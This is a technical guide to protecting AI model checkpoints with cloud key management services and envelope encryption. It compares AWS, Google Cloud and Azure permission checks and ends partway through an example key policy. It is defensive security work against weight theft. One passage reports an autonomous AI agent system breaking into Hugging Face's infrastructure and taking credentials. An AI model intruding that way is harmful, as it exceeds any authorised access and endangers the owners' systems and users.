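# Using key management service policies to control who can decrypt model checkpoints

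## Checkpoints, data keys and the two permissions a reader needs

A key management service (KMS) holds cryptographic keys and uses them only for callers its policies allow. Amazon, Google and Alibaba each sell one as part of their cloud platforms, and customers use it to encrypt disks, databases and backups. AI developers can also use a KMS to protect model checkpoints, the files in which they save a model's state during training. Anyone who can read a checkpoint can copy the model and run it. If the developer encrypts the checkpoints and keeps the keys in a KMS, a reader needs two permissions: one to fetch the file from storage and one to use the key that decrypts it.

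The second permission is useful even though developers already control who may read their storage, mainly because files in a large organisation get copied. As the copies accumulate, so do the rights to read them, while the key stays in one place.

### What a checkpoint contains

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that computes with them. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, and machines fail in that time. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected failures. The training job therefore saves its state at intervals so that it can restart from the last save after a crash.

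A clean restart needs both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates them. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two "moments" for every parameter, which are moving averages of the gradient (the direction in which the parameter should change) and of its square. A job that resumes without them can show large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026). Most large runs also compute with 16-bit weights, such as bf16, while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy (fp32) so that very small changes are not lost to rounding. Han and colleagues count a total of 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the 16-bit weights and 12 for the fp32 copy and the two moments.

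Some training software saves less. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which documents the software behind the Olmo language models, itemises a real checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters. The checkpoint takes up 1,863 GiB, almost exactly the size of three fp32 arrays of 621 GiB each, or 12 bytes per parameter. The software doesn't save the 16-bit weights because it rebuilds them from the fp32 copy on loading. Everything else (step counters, position in the training data, random number generator states, run configuration and a manifest of the data) takes up about 0.04 GiB.

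For a worked example, take a model with 10^12 parameters whose developer saves all 14 bytes:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| fp32 copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two moments | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Each GPU worker holds a slice of the training state and writes it to its own file, called a shard. With 4,096 workers, the 14 TB checkpoint becomes 4,096 shards of about 3.4 GB each. If the job saves every hour for 60 days, it produces 1,440 checkpoints, or about 5.9 million shards, which take up about 20 petabytes if none are deleted. For evaluation and serving users, the developer exports only the bf16 weights, which take up 2 TB in 500 files of 4 GB each.

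### Why a copied checkpoint is a stolen model

Reproducing a frontier model from scratch takes data, compute and research, but someone who has the weights needs very little else to use it. The research organisation RAND (2024) listed only two further prerequisites, the computing power to run the model and its architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. It also noted that a thief might infer the architecture, i.e. the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, from the structure of the weights. A full training checkpoint makes that inference easier. Olmo-core checkpoints, for instance, label every array with a name and a shape and include the run's configuration.

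A thief can also take just 2 TB of the 14 TB checkpoint, because the model runs without the optimizer state, which is useful for continuing the training run. The bf16 weights are an obvious target, but the fp32 copy works just as well after rounding. A developer who restricts access to the exported weights but leaves the hourly training checkpoints loosely guarded has therefore protected very little, at least once training is far enough along for the model to be worth stealing.

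A thief who obtains the weights gains most of the developer's investment. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and calls the weights the end-product of that spending. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or serve them at negligible marginal cost. Theft also puts the public at risk, because many of a model's safeguards are trained behaviour that anyone with the weights can train away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain developers.

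The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. The argument for protecting checkpoints therefore rests much more on their value and on how often intruders get into comparable systems than on a record of stolen weights.

### The programs that touch a checkpoint

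People rarely open checkpoints by hand. Programs do, and each program calls cloud services under a machine identity, an account or role that belongs to a program and not to a person. The identity proves itself with credentials. AWS's *Machine-to-machine identity management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, favours temporary credentials over long-lived ones, since a stolen temporary credential soon expires. In the running example four sorts of program matter:

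- The training job writes 4,096 shards every hour. It reads them back only when it restarts, and sometimes not even then. TierCheck keeps extra copies in the memory of the training machines and their neighbours, so that recovery from a software crash or a single failed machine usually needs nothing from remote storage.
- Evaluation jobs load the weights from selected checkpoints to measure how the model is coming along.
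- Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, load the 2 TB of exported weights when they start. A popular model needs many of them, and *CloakLM* describes them as spread over rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant sites, all working from checkpoints that stay the same across millions of requests.
- The backup service copies files from one place to another and has no use for their contents.

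These identities deserve attention because a cloud service cannot distinguish a program from an intruder who has the program's credentials. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. An intruder with such credentials can do whatever the affected programs could do, so it matters which of them can open a checkpoint.

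### Envelope encryption, step by step

The second permission comes from envelope encryption, which uses two kinds of key. A KMS key stays inside the KMS. AWS keeps its KMS keys in hardware security modules, which are dedicated cryptographic appliances, and provides no way to export one in plaintext. Callers can only send the service a small piece of data to encrypt or decrypt. The KMS or the writer generates a data key, typically 32 random bytes, for use outside the KMS. The data key encrypts the file, and the KMS key encrypts the data key. Google's documentation calls the KMS key a "key encryption key" and the data key a "data encryption key".

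The practical reason for using both a KMS key and a data key is the size of the checkpoint. AWS's *Encrypt* gives a limit of 4 KB per call for data encrypted directly under a KMS key, so a single 14 TB checkpoint would need about 3.4 billion calls.

Here is how a training worker writes one shard, following the pattern in AWS's *GenerateDataKey*:

1. The worker calls the operation GenerateDataKey and names a KMS key. The KMS checks that the worker's identity has permission for that operation on that key.
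2. The KMS generates a random data key and returns it in two forms, one in plaintext and one encrypted under the KMS key.
3. The worker encrypts its 3.4 GB shard with the plaintext data key, on its own machine.
4. The worker erases the plaintext data key from memory.
5. The worker stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted shard.

Nothing in storage can now open the shard. To read it, another program has to go back through the KMS:

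1. The reader fetches the encrypted shard and the encrypted data key. This takes the storage permission.
2. The reader sends the encrypted data key to the KMS in a Decrypt call. This takes the key permission.
3. If the policies allow it, the KMS decrypts the data key and returns it in plaintext.
4. The reader decrypts the shard on its own machine and erases the plaintext data key.

Writing a checkpoint uses the GenerateDataKey operation, and reading one uses Decrypt. An administrator can allow one without the other, which makes it possible to design training jobs that cannot read back their own output.

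Providers differ in how the data key is generated. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* recommends that the writer generate the data key locally and send it to the KMS only to be encrypted, or "wrapped". The stored result has the same form, but the quality of the data key now depends on the writer's random number generator instead of the provider's. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS* explains that Tink, Google's encryption library, then joins the wrapped key to the encrypted data. Storing the two together is sensible because, as Alibaba Cloud warns, a customer who loses the encrypted data key cannot recover the data at all. AWS notes that this does not weaken secrecy, because the encrypted data key is useless to anyone who cannot use the KMS key.

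The writer can also attach an encryption context, a set of labels such as the run name and step number. A reader must then repeat the labels exactly or the Decrypt call fails. The labels are not secret, and AWS warns that they may appear in plaintext in logs.

A developer still has to decide how many files share a data key. Alibaba Cloud recommends a separate key for each file, which limits the damage if one leaks, and Google Cloud recommends a new one for every write. In the running example, one key per file means 4,096 calls to the KMS every hour and about 5.9 million data keys over the 60 days. One key per checkpoint would need only 1,440, but a single leaked key would then decrypt a whole model, whereas a leaked shard key would decrypt only a 3.4 GB fragment that can't run by itself.

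### What never reaches the KMS

The weights never pass through the KMS. For each 3.4 GB shard, the KMS handles a 32-byte key and some labels, and the developer's machines encrypt the shard itself. An intruder who breached the KMS would therefore still need the files to get the model. It also means that the KMS can refuse a Decrypt call but cannot distinguish an evaluation job that loads the weights and discards them from one that writes them unencrypted to a shared disk.

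AWS's *Generate data keys* states that the service "does not store, manage, or track your data keys". The KMS does log the calls, but it does not enforce the step in which a program erases the plaintext data key. A program that keeps the key can decrypt the same shard a year later without another call, even if its permission has since been withdrawn. The key permission therefore controls only whether a program can open files it has not opened before.

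### Two lists of names

To read a checkpoint protected by envelope encryption, an identity needs permission to fetch the file and permission to have its data key decrypted.

The list of people and services that can read the stored checkpoints tends to grow. Teams put checkpoints in shared buckets (cloud storage containers) because several groups need them. The backup service makes a second copy in another location, with its own permissions. Administrators let a research role read everything in an account because listing the buckets one at a time is tedious. All of this can happen without an attacker or a noticeable mistake. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a fine-tuning job on a shared cluster that writes weights and optimizer states to paths which every user can read. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes incorrect configuration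 and "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND drew the list from expert interviews and from attacks on digital systems in general, so it shows that such routes are realistic but doesn't measure how common they are at AI developers.

The list of identities allowed to decrypt checkpoints can stay short, because AWS gives nobody a right to a KMS key by default, not even the person who created it or the account's root user. Someone must explicitly allow access. Every KMS key has exactly one key policy, which states which identities may manage the key and which may use it. A grant is a separate permission that lets one identity perform named operations with one key. AWS recommends grants for temporary access, since an administrator can revoke one without editing any policy.

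Every copy of a shard needs the same KMS key to decrypt it, no matter how many copies exist or which buckets hold them. A new copy adds names to the list of those with storage permission but not to the list of those who can use the key. This is the main argument for using a KMS to protect checkpoints. Google Cloud makes the same argument about data in general, calling a central key service "a singular point" at which to audit and restrict access. In the running example, the backup service shows the benefit most clearly. It needs storage permission for all 20 petabytes but no permission on the key, so an intruder who steals its credentials gets only ciphertext. Without the encryption, the same credentials would expose every checkpoint of the run.

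The claim holds only under conditions that the later sections establish, and a developer can easily break them without noticing. If the storage service decrypts the file for whoever requests it, a program may receive plaintext weights without handling a data key, so it matters whose permission the KMS checked. AWS's default key policy also lets account-level policies grant rights to the key, so a broad role of the sort that lengthened the first list can lengthen the second too. Anyone who may edit the key policy or create grants can add a name, including their own. A training job with permission to decrypt appears on the list as one name, even though it runs on 4,096 workers, any of which an intruder might control.

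Even a perfectly kept list does not protect the running model. An inference server must hold the 2 TB of weights in memory in plaintext to answer requests, so an intruder who controls that machine can read them without either permission.

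## Choosing where decryption happens, which decides whose permission is checked

A developer who encrypts checkpoints has to choose which machines encrypt and decrypt them. With client-side encryption, the developer's own machines encrypt each shard before uploading it and decrypt it after downloading it, as in the steps above, so the storage service holds only ciphertext. With server-side encryption, programs upload and download plaintext, and the storage service encrypts the files before writing them to its disks. Server-side encryption is more convenient because the developer can turn it on with a bucket setting and leave the training code unchanged.

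Both designs can use a KMS key that the developer created, so an engineer could describe either as "encrypted with our own key", but that doesn't specify whose identity the KMS checks. In some server-side designs, the KMS checks the program that requested the file. In others, it checks only the storage service, which has standing permission to decrypt, so the key policy can't keep out individual readers.

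### One read through Amazon S3

Amazon S3 is AWS's storage service for files, which it calls objects. Suppose an evaluation job runs under a role named eval-reader and wants one of the 500 files of exported weights. The bucket uses SSE-KMS, S3's name for server-side encryption with a KMS key, and the developer has chosen a customer-managed key, i.e. one whose policy the developer writes. Based on AWS's *Forward access sessions* and its AWS guide to SSE-KMS, the read goes like this:

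1. The job sends S3 a GetObject request signed with eval-reader's credentials. S3 checks that eval-reader may read the object.
2. S3 takes the encrypted data key, which it stored with the object, and sends it to the KMS in a Decrypt request. The request travels in a forward access session, which passes along the identity of the original caller.
3. The KMS checks that eval-reader may decrypt with this KMS key. If not, the download fails.
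4. The KMS returns the plaintext data key to S3. S3 decrypts the 4 GB file, removes the data key from memory and sends the plaintext to the job.

The job never calls the KMS or receives a data key, but it still needs permission to use both the bucket and the key. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* describes a way to confirm this. An administrator gives a virtual machine a role that can use both, and checks that uploads and downloads work. The administrator then removes the role from the key policy, changing nothing else, and the same commands fail. The guide recommends that separate teams manage the bucket and the key, so that a mistake by the storage team doesn't expose any plaintext.

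SSE-KMS has an awkward consequence for the backup service in the running example, which was supposed to copy all 20 petabytes without any permission on the key. S3 decrypts an object or refuses the request, and it has no way to hand over the ciphertext. A backup service that reads through S3 therefore needs the Decrypt permission, and an intruder with its credentials can open every checkpoint. To make backups that the backup service can't read, the developer needs client-side encryption. (Uploads in parts also need the Decrypt permission, which causes similar trouble for training jobs.)

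The check on the requester also depends on which key S3 used. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new object by default with keys that it manages itself. The developer cannot write a policy for these keys, so permission to read the object is enough to decrypt it. If an upload request specifies KMS encryption but no key, S3 may use an "AWS managed key", which AWS creates in the customer's account. The KMS then checks the requester, but that key's policy, which the customer cannot edit, lets any identity in the account use the key through S3. A training job that omits the key's name can therefore write shards that look properly encrypted but are readable by every identity in the account with storage permission.

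AWS suggests a bucket policy that rejects uploads that don't specify the right key. The policy applies only to new uploads, so the developer has to find and re-encrypt older objects.

S3 Bucket Keys also weaken the permission check. To make fewer KMS calls, S3 obtains a short-lived key for the whole bucket and derives the objects' data keys from it. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, this can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent, but S3 doesn't check later requests that use the cached key against the key policy. S3 fetches the key at least once for each requester, and all programs that use the same role with the same restrictions count as one requester. A role that never had permission therefore still cannot decrypt the objects, but a role that has just lost permission may be able to keep reading them until the cached key expires.

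Bucket Keys also change the encryption context from the object's name to the bucket's name, so a policy that allowed eval-reader to decrypt only certain checkpoints by name would stop working. Bucket Keys leave fewer entries in the KMS log as well. For a bucket of model weights, with a few thousand large files per checkpoint, the saving seems too small to justify these drawbacks.

### The same read through Google Cloud and Azure

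With customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) in Google Cloud Storage, the developer creates a key in Google's KMS and selects it for the bucket. Each project has a "service agent", an account that belongs to Cloud Storage and that it uses to encrypt and decrypt data. Google Cloud's *Use customer-managed encryption keys* instructs the administrator to give this agent the role that allows it to encrypt and decrypt with the key.

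When the evaluation job asks for its 4 GB file, Cloud Storage checks that the job has the storage.objects.get permission. The service agent then decrypts the file using its own permission on the key. Google Cloud lists only two conditions for this step: the agent still has permission, and nobody has disabled or destroyed the key. According to Google Cloud's overview of CMEK, ["No additional requester access is required"](#).

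irivai, a user of Google's community forum, ran into this while trying to make Cloud Storage use the key permission of an account irivai had created. The user restricted the service agent's role to find out which account mattered. The request failed with an instruction to authorise the Cloud Storage service account.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, achieves the same result with a different arrangement of keys. Azure Storage encrypts the data in a storage account with an account encryption key, and Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's KMS, wraps that key with the customer's key. According to Microsoft, when data is read, Azure Storage uses Key Vault to unwrap the account key, authenticating as a managed identity, which is a machine identity the customer has assigned to the storage account. That identity needs three key permissions (get, wrapkey and unwrapkey). The evaluation job needs only a role that lets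 it read the stored files.

Cribl, whose data service reads and writes files in Azure Storage, tells its customers that the service never accesses their key and needs no Key Vault permission.

On both clouds, anyone with storage permission gets plaintext. If the backup service's credentials leak, an intruder can download all 1,440 checkpoints, even though the developer created the key and wrote a policy that names only one identity. The policy lists the key's only user accurately, but that user is a service that decrypts for everyone with storage permission.

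On these clouds, a customer-managed key still lets the developer choose where the key is stored, see when the storage service uses it, and disable it in an emergency. On Azure, disabling the key makes reads fail for all users. This helps during a theft in progress, but it also stops the training job and the inference servers, and the developer can't use it to block just one reader. Google Cloud encrypts object names and most other metadata separately, so someone with storage permission could still list the runs and delete the shards after the key is disabled.

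Google and Microsoft do offer a server-side option in which the reader must have a key. Google Cloud's *Customer-supplied encryption keys* describes requests that carry the raw key, which Google then uses to protect the keys that encrypt the data. Microsoft's *Determine which Azure Storage encryption key model is in use* mentions a similar option for individual requests to its file storage. If a developer stored these raw keys only in wrapped form, each reader would have to call the KMS to unwrap one, and the KMS would check the reader's identity. However, the developer's programs would have to manage data keys, which is much of the work of client-side encryption, and the provider would still handle both the keys and the plaintext.

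### Disks, shared file systems and caches

Training and inference machines often copy checkpoints from object storage to faster storage. The copy may have its own encryption, with its own rule about who needs the key.

For an encrypted disk, the cloud provider obtains the data key when someone attaches the disk to a machine, and the operating system then presents readable files. On AWS, the identity that attaches the disk needs permission on the key. On Google Cloud, the compute service's own agent needs it, as Google Cloud's *About Backup for GKE CMEK encryption* shows for new volumes in a cluster. On Azure, an identity attached to a group of disks uses the key. On all three, a program that later runs on the machine needs only the operating system's permission to read the file. Disk encryption therefore protects a checkpoint from someone who removes the physical drive or copies the raw disk,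 but not from an intruder who has logged in.

Shared file systems extend the same problem to many machines. Lustre, a parallel file system common in large computing clusters, lets thousands of machines read the same files at high speed. AWS's managed version, FSx for Lustre, can load files from a linked S3 bucket. AWS's *Using service-linked roles for Amazon FSx* explains that each linked file system gets its own role for reaching S3. If the bucket uses SSE-KMS, the administrator must give that role permission to decrypt, according to AWS's *Working with server-side encrypted Amazon S3 buckets*.

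Here S3 and the KMS both check the file system's permissions rather than the user's. Once the file system has loaded the exported weights, it automatically decrypts them for any user who can mount it and has permission to read the files. If 300 researchers have the file system mounted and the directory is readable by everyone, a key policy that names only the file system lets all 300 read the decrypted weights.

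AWS also gives a broader sample policy that allows every FSx file system in the account to use the key for a given bucket. Under that policy, anyone who can create a file system and link it to the bucket can open the checkpoints without being listed as a key user. The narrower sample, which names one file system, is much safer.

The file system also encrypts its own disks, with a key that may be unrelated to the bucket's. AWS's *Encrypting data at rest* says that customers can choose the KMS key for a persistent file system, but that the service manages the keys for a scratch file system, which is meant for temporary data. The developer's key therefore no longer protects a checkpoint copied to scratch storage, and disabling that key would not make the copy unreadable.

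Cached copies are the easiest to overlook. Model-loading programs commonly keep downloaded files on a local drive so that the next start is faster, and some clusters pass files between machines to reduce load on the storage service. TierCheck, the checkpointing system described earlier, keeps copies in the memory of neighbouring machines. If one program caches a decrypted checkpoint, another program with access to the cache can read it without the key. A developer who wants the key permission to control who can read a checkpoint has to know about each of these copies, and either keep them encrypted or assume that everyone with access to them can read the checkpoint.

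### Client-side encryption

With client-side encryption, the program that needs the weights calls the KMS directly, under its own machine identity. The check on the key doesn't depend on how the storage service works, so it is the same on S3, Google Cloud Storage, Azure, a Lustre mount or a local hard drive. The backup service can copy shards without being able to decrypt them. Microsoft lists both client-side encryption and encryption by the service among the options for Azure Storage.

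In exchange, the developer has to handle the cryptography. The usual choice is AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with a method for detecting changes to the ciphertext. It takes a key, a message and a nonce, which is a 12-byte number that must never repeat under the same key. It produces ciphertext of the same length as the message, plus a 16-byte tag. If anyone alters the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

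**Message size.** AES-GCM encrypts a message in 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter. With two counter values unavailable for data, the longest possible message is

(2^32 − 2) × 16 bytes = 2^36 − 32 bytes,

or just under 64 GiB. A 3.4 GB shard fits comfortably. A developer who put all 2 TB of exported weights in one file would have to split it into at least 30 messages.

Even the 3.4 GB shard is worth splitting, because the tag covers the whole message. A reader has to process all 3.4 GB before it can verify any of it, so it can't safely load one array from the middle. If the writer encrypts it in 1 MiB segments, the shard becomes about 3,260 messages that the reader can check and decrypt separately. The extra tags add only about 52 KB.

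Splitting also gives an attacker new options, such as reordering the segments or cutting off the end of the file. Each remaining segment would still pass its check. The writer therefore has to bind each segment's position, and a marker for the last one, into the encryption. The streaming mode of Google's Tink library does this by including both in the nonce. Developers should use such a library rather than design their own format.

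**Nonce reuse.** AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of pseudorandom bytes, and combines it with the message by exclusive-or (⊕), a bit-by-bit comparison. If a writer encrypts two messages, P₁ and P₂, with the same key and nonce, the stream S is the same for both:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The stream cancels out, so anyone who knows one of the messages, perhaps from an older leaked checkpoint, can work out the other without the key. Reuse can also reveal enough for an attacker to forge valid tags.

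Training jobs can easily reuse nonces with the same data key. If all 4,096 workers share a data key and each numbers its segments from zero, every nonce occurs 4,096 times in a single checkpoint. A job that restarts after a crash also repeats nonces if it keeps the old data key and resets its counter.

Random nonces need no coordination, but they can collide by chance. NIST, the US standards agency, limits AES-GCM to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) messages per key when nonces are random. The 14 TB checkpoint contains about 13.4 million segments of 1 MiB, so one data key could safely encrypt a whole checkpoint. A single data key for the entire 60-day run would pass the limit after about 320 hourly checkpoints, which is less than two weeks. Using a fresh data key for every shard avoids this problem because each key encrypts only about 3,260 segments, and a simple counter is enough to generate the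 nonces.

Modern processors have dedicated AES instructions, and a single core can typically encrypt several gigabytes per second. Even at a cautious 2 GB/s, each training worker needs a negligible 1.7 seconds of one core's time per hour to encrypt its shard.

Loading is a bit more demanding because one inference server must decrypt all 2 TB, which would take a single core about 17 minutes. Over a network connection of 100 gigabits per second, the download alone takes 160 seconds, and seven cores in parallel can decrypt the data as fast as it arrives. The developer can no longer use some faster ways of loading, such as mapping a file straight into memory or moving it from disk to GPU without passing through the CPU.

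A server that loads 500 files, each encrypted with its own data key, makes 500 Decrypt calls every time it starts. If 1,000 servers restart together, the KMS receives 500,000 calls. Using one data key for the whole export reduces this to 1,000. Sharing a data key adds little risk here, even though a leak would expose more files, because every inference server holds the complete model anyway.

One disadvantage of client-side encryption compared with SSE-KMS is that readers receive the data keys. An intruder who took over a reader could use the KMS to decrypt all 5.9 million data keys of the run. At 32 bytes each, the keys total about 190 MB, which is far easier to smuggle out than 20 petabytes, and the intruder could use them to decrypt any encrypted copy obtained later. With SSE-KMS, only S3 receives the data keys, so the intruder has to download the files while the reader still has permission.

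**Software support.** Most checkpointing software writes plaintext and leaves encryption to the storage layer. PyTorch's distributed checkpoint library lets developers supply their own code for reading and writing storage, which is a natural place to add encryption and KMS calls. The common safetensors file format has no built-in encryption.

CoreWeave's Tensorizer can encrypt weights as it saves them, and the inference server vLLM can load the result. Tensorizer uses a cipher other than AES-GCM and leaves the names and shapes of the arrays readable. The developer has to supply the key, and so still has to write the code that calls the KMS. For other serving tools, a small program can decrypt the files into a memory-backed directory before the server starts. The server then needs no changes, but the directory holds another plaintext copy to guard.

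On Google Cloud and Azure, I consider client-side encryption close to essential for a developer who wants the key policy to control who can read checkpoints. The case is weaker on AWS, because SSE-KMS with a customer-managed key already checks each requester's permission to use the key. The main reasons to add client-side encryption there are to let backup jobs copy checkpoints they can't decrypt and to keep copies encrypted after they leave S3.

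### Limiting a key to one service

AWS lets an administrator add a condition named kms:ViaService to a key policy, so that an identity can use the key only through a particular service. This statement allows eval-reader to decrypt through S3 in one region:

```
{
  "Sid": "EvalReadsThroughS3Only",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/eval-reader"
  },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
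  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "kms:ViaService": "s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com"
    }
  }
}
```

In a key policy, the asterisk after "Resource" refers only to the key the policy is attached to. If no other statement or grant gives eval-reader access, the condition blocks any Decrypt call the role makes directly to KMS. It also stops the role from using the key to open an encrypted disk, because that request would come through a different service. The role can then decrypt only through requests to S3, which are also subject to the bucket's own rules.

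The condition doesn't stop an intruder who has eval-reader's credentials from downloading the weights through S3. It also doesn't block shared file systems. AWS uses the same condition in its sample policies for FSx, since the file system also reads the bucket through S3. AWS notes that the condition applies only to forward access sessions, so it doesn't affect calls that a service makes purely on its own behalf.

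A developer who uses client-side encryption must leave this condition out, because the programs call the KMS directly and the statement would never match. A more useful rule there denies Decrypt when aws:ViaAWSService is true, which, according to AWS, is the case whenever one service forwards a request to another. This prevents someone from reusing the checkpoint key for a bucket or disk whose files AWS would decrypt on a reader's behalf.

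Many developers want a key to work only from inside their own private network, and where the KMS call comes from affects how they can enforce this. With client-side encryption, the reader's machine calls the KMS, so the key policy can require the private network directly. With SSE-KMS, S3 makes the call, and the private network details in the original request do not carry over, so a blanket rule can block legitimate reads. AWS's *How do I resolve Access Denied errors* covers a similar failure for roles restricted by IP address, and its remedy is to exempt calls that AWS services make for the role. The developer then has to enforce the network restriction on the request to S3 instead.

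### Storage permission without key permission

The table covers an identity that can read the stored file, or the mounted disk or directory, but has no permission on the developer's KMS key.

| Design | Whose key permission counts | Can the identity obtain plaintext? |
|---|---|---|
| S3 with S3's own default keys | Nobody's | Yes |
| S3 with the AWS managed key | The requester's, but the policy admits the whole account | Yes, from within the account |
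| S3 with a customer-managed key | The requester's | No, though a role that recently lost permission may keep access for a while if Bucket Keys are on |
| Google Cloud Storage with a customer-managed key | The service agent's | Yes |
| Azure Storage with a customer-managed key | The storage account's managed identity's | Yes |
| Google or Azure with a raw key in each request | The requester's, if the developer keeps the raw keys wrapped under a KMS key | No |
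| Encrypted disk, already attached | That of whoever attached it, or of the provider's service | Yes |
| FSx for Lustre linked to an encrypted bucket | The file system's | Yes |
| Local cache of decrypted files | Nobody's | Yes |
| Client-side encryption, on any storage | The reader's | No, unless another program has saved a decrypted copy |

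## Writing the key policy and separating key administrators from key users

With client-side encryption, or with a customer-managed key on S3, the KMS checks whether the reader itself may use the key. The developer has to decide which identities pass that check and who may change the list. On AWS, most of these rules go in the key policy, a short JSON document.

### How AWS decides a request

Several kinds of rule besides the key policy can affect a Decrypt call. Users and roles have their own identity policies, which administrators manage in AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM). Each grant adds permissions for one identity. A company can also join its AWS accounts into an organisation and set limits on all of them. Service control policies restrict what the identities in those accounts may do, and resource control policies restrict what anyone may do to the accounts' resources, including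 keys.

AWS evaluates these rules together, but the outcome matches a simple procedure. Suppose eval-reader, the evaluation job's role, asks to decrypt a data key with a KMS key in its own account:

1. If any policy that applies to the request explicitly denies it, the KMS refuses, whatever the other policies allow.
2. The KMS applies limits such as service control policies. These allow everything until an administrator tightens them, and they can't give eval-reader a permission it lacks.
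3. The KMS looks for an explicit permission. It can come from a statement in the key policy, from a grant, or from an identity policy on the role. The identity policy counts only if the key policy lets the account use identity policies for this key.
4. If the KMS finds no permission, it refuses.

Within one account, a request therefore needs only one permission, but a single denial overrides any number of permissions. Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a guide on a personal engineering site, lists six types of AWS policy that can deny a request and three that can allow one.

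Both accounts must allow a cross-account request. If the key is in account 444455556666 and the eval-reader role is in 111122223333, the key policy must allow the role or its account, and an identity policy in the role's account must also allow the call. According to AWS's *KMS key access and permissions*, a grant doesn't remove the need for that identity policy.

A key normally has one key policy, but if its owner shares it through AWS Resource Access Manager, that service creates a second one. The second policy can only allow access, and a denial in the main policy overrides it. Anyone who audits a shared key by reading only the main policy will miss the accounts that the second one allows.

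### The default statement and the risk of lockout

A developer who creates a key through AWS's programming interface and doesn't supply a policy gets a single statement. Apart from its label, it looks like this in AWS's *Default key policy*:

```
{
  "Sid": "DelegateToTheAccount",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:root"},
  "Action": "kms:*",
  "Resource": "*"
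}
```

In this line, "root" refers to the whole AWS account, not just the root user, which is the all-powerful login every account has. The statement lets the account's administrators grant permission for any operation on the key, including Decrypt, through identity policies, but it doesn't give any role a permission by itself.

This defeats much of the purpose of a second permission. The people who manage storage permissions usually edit identity policies, and with this statement in place they can grant a role kms:Decrypt in the same edit that gives it access to the bucket, perhaps without noticing. If 40 engineers share a role that allows every action on every resource, all 40 can decrypt the checkpoints as soon as the key exists, even though the key policy names none of them. The AWS console adds lists of key administrators and key users but keeps the delegation statement above them, so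 the lists look complete but omit anyone who gets access through an identity policy.

The default helps prevent customers from losing control of a key. If a key policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the customer has to ask AWS Support to restore access. With a checkpoint key, the readers named in the policy could still decrypt, but nobody could add a reader, remove a compromised one or disable the key. If the reader roles were also deleted, 20 petabytes of checkpoints would be unreadable. Recreating a deleted role under the same name doesn't help, because AWS ties the policy entry to the original role's internal identifier. A deployment script that deletes and recreates roles can therefore lock people out by accident.

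When someone creates a key, AWS KMS checks that the creator will still be able to change its policy, but this check can't prevent a later deletion.

AWS's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* describes a sensible compromise. The administrator keeps the statement but adds a condition that the caller's aws:PrincipalType must be "Account", which is true only of the root user. Identity policies can then no longer grant access to the key, but the root user can still repair the key policy. Even this isn't an absolute barrier, since Wittig (2024), in *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, shows that an account's administrators may be able to regain access to a locked-out key through AWS Support.

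Removing delegation still leaves IAM administrators an indirect way to decrypt. The key policy names roles, and each role has a trust policy that determines who may assume it. Someone who can edit eval-reader's trust policy, or start a machine that runs as eval-reader, gets its right to decrypt without changing the key policy. The trust policies of reader roles therefore need as much protection as the key policy.

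### Google and Azure

Google Cloud attaches access policies to keys and to the projects, folders and organisation above them. Permissions granted at a higher level also apply to the keys below, so a person who can decrypt at the project level can decrypt with every key in the project. Google's administrator role for keys doesn't include encryption or decryption. Each has its own role, so a training job can be allowed only to encrypt checkpoints and a reader only to decrypt them. The Owner role on a project does include decryption, so the usual remedy is to put keys in a separate project that has no owner.

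In Azure, administrators can assign roles on a subscription, a vault or a single key, and a role assigned at one level also applies to everything below it. The built-in Key Vault Crypto Officer role can both manage keys and use them, so a developer who wants to separate the two has to define a custom role. Vaults that still use the older "access policy" system are weaker because anyone with the common Contributor role on such a vault can add themselves to its list of key users.

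### An example policy

The following policy is for a key that protects checkpoints of heron-1t, the model in the running example. It assumes client-side encryption, with the key and all the roles in one account.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Id": "heron-1t-checkpoints",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "RootUserRepairsPolicy",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:root"},
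      "Action": [
        "kms:DescribeKey",
        "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
        "kms:PutKeyPolicy"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalType": "Account"
      }}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "Administrators",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {
        "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/key-admin"
      },
      "Action": [
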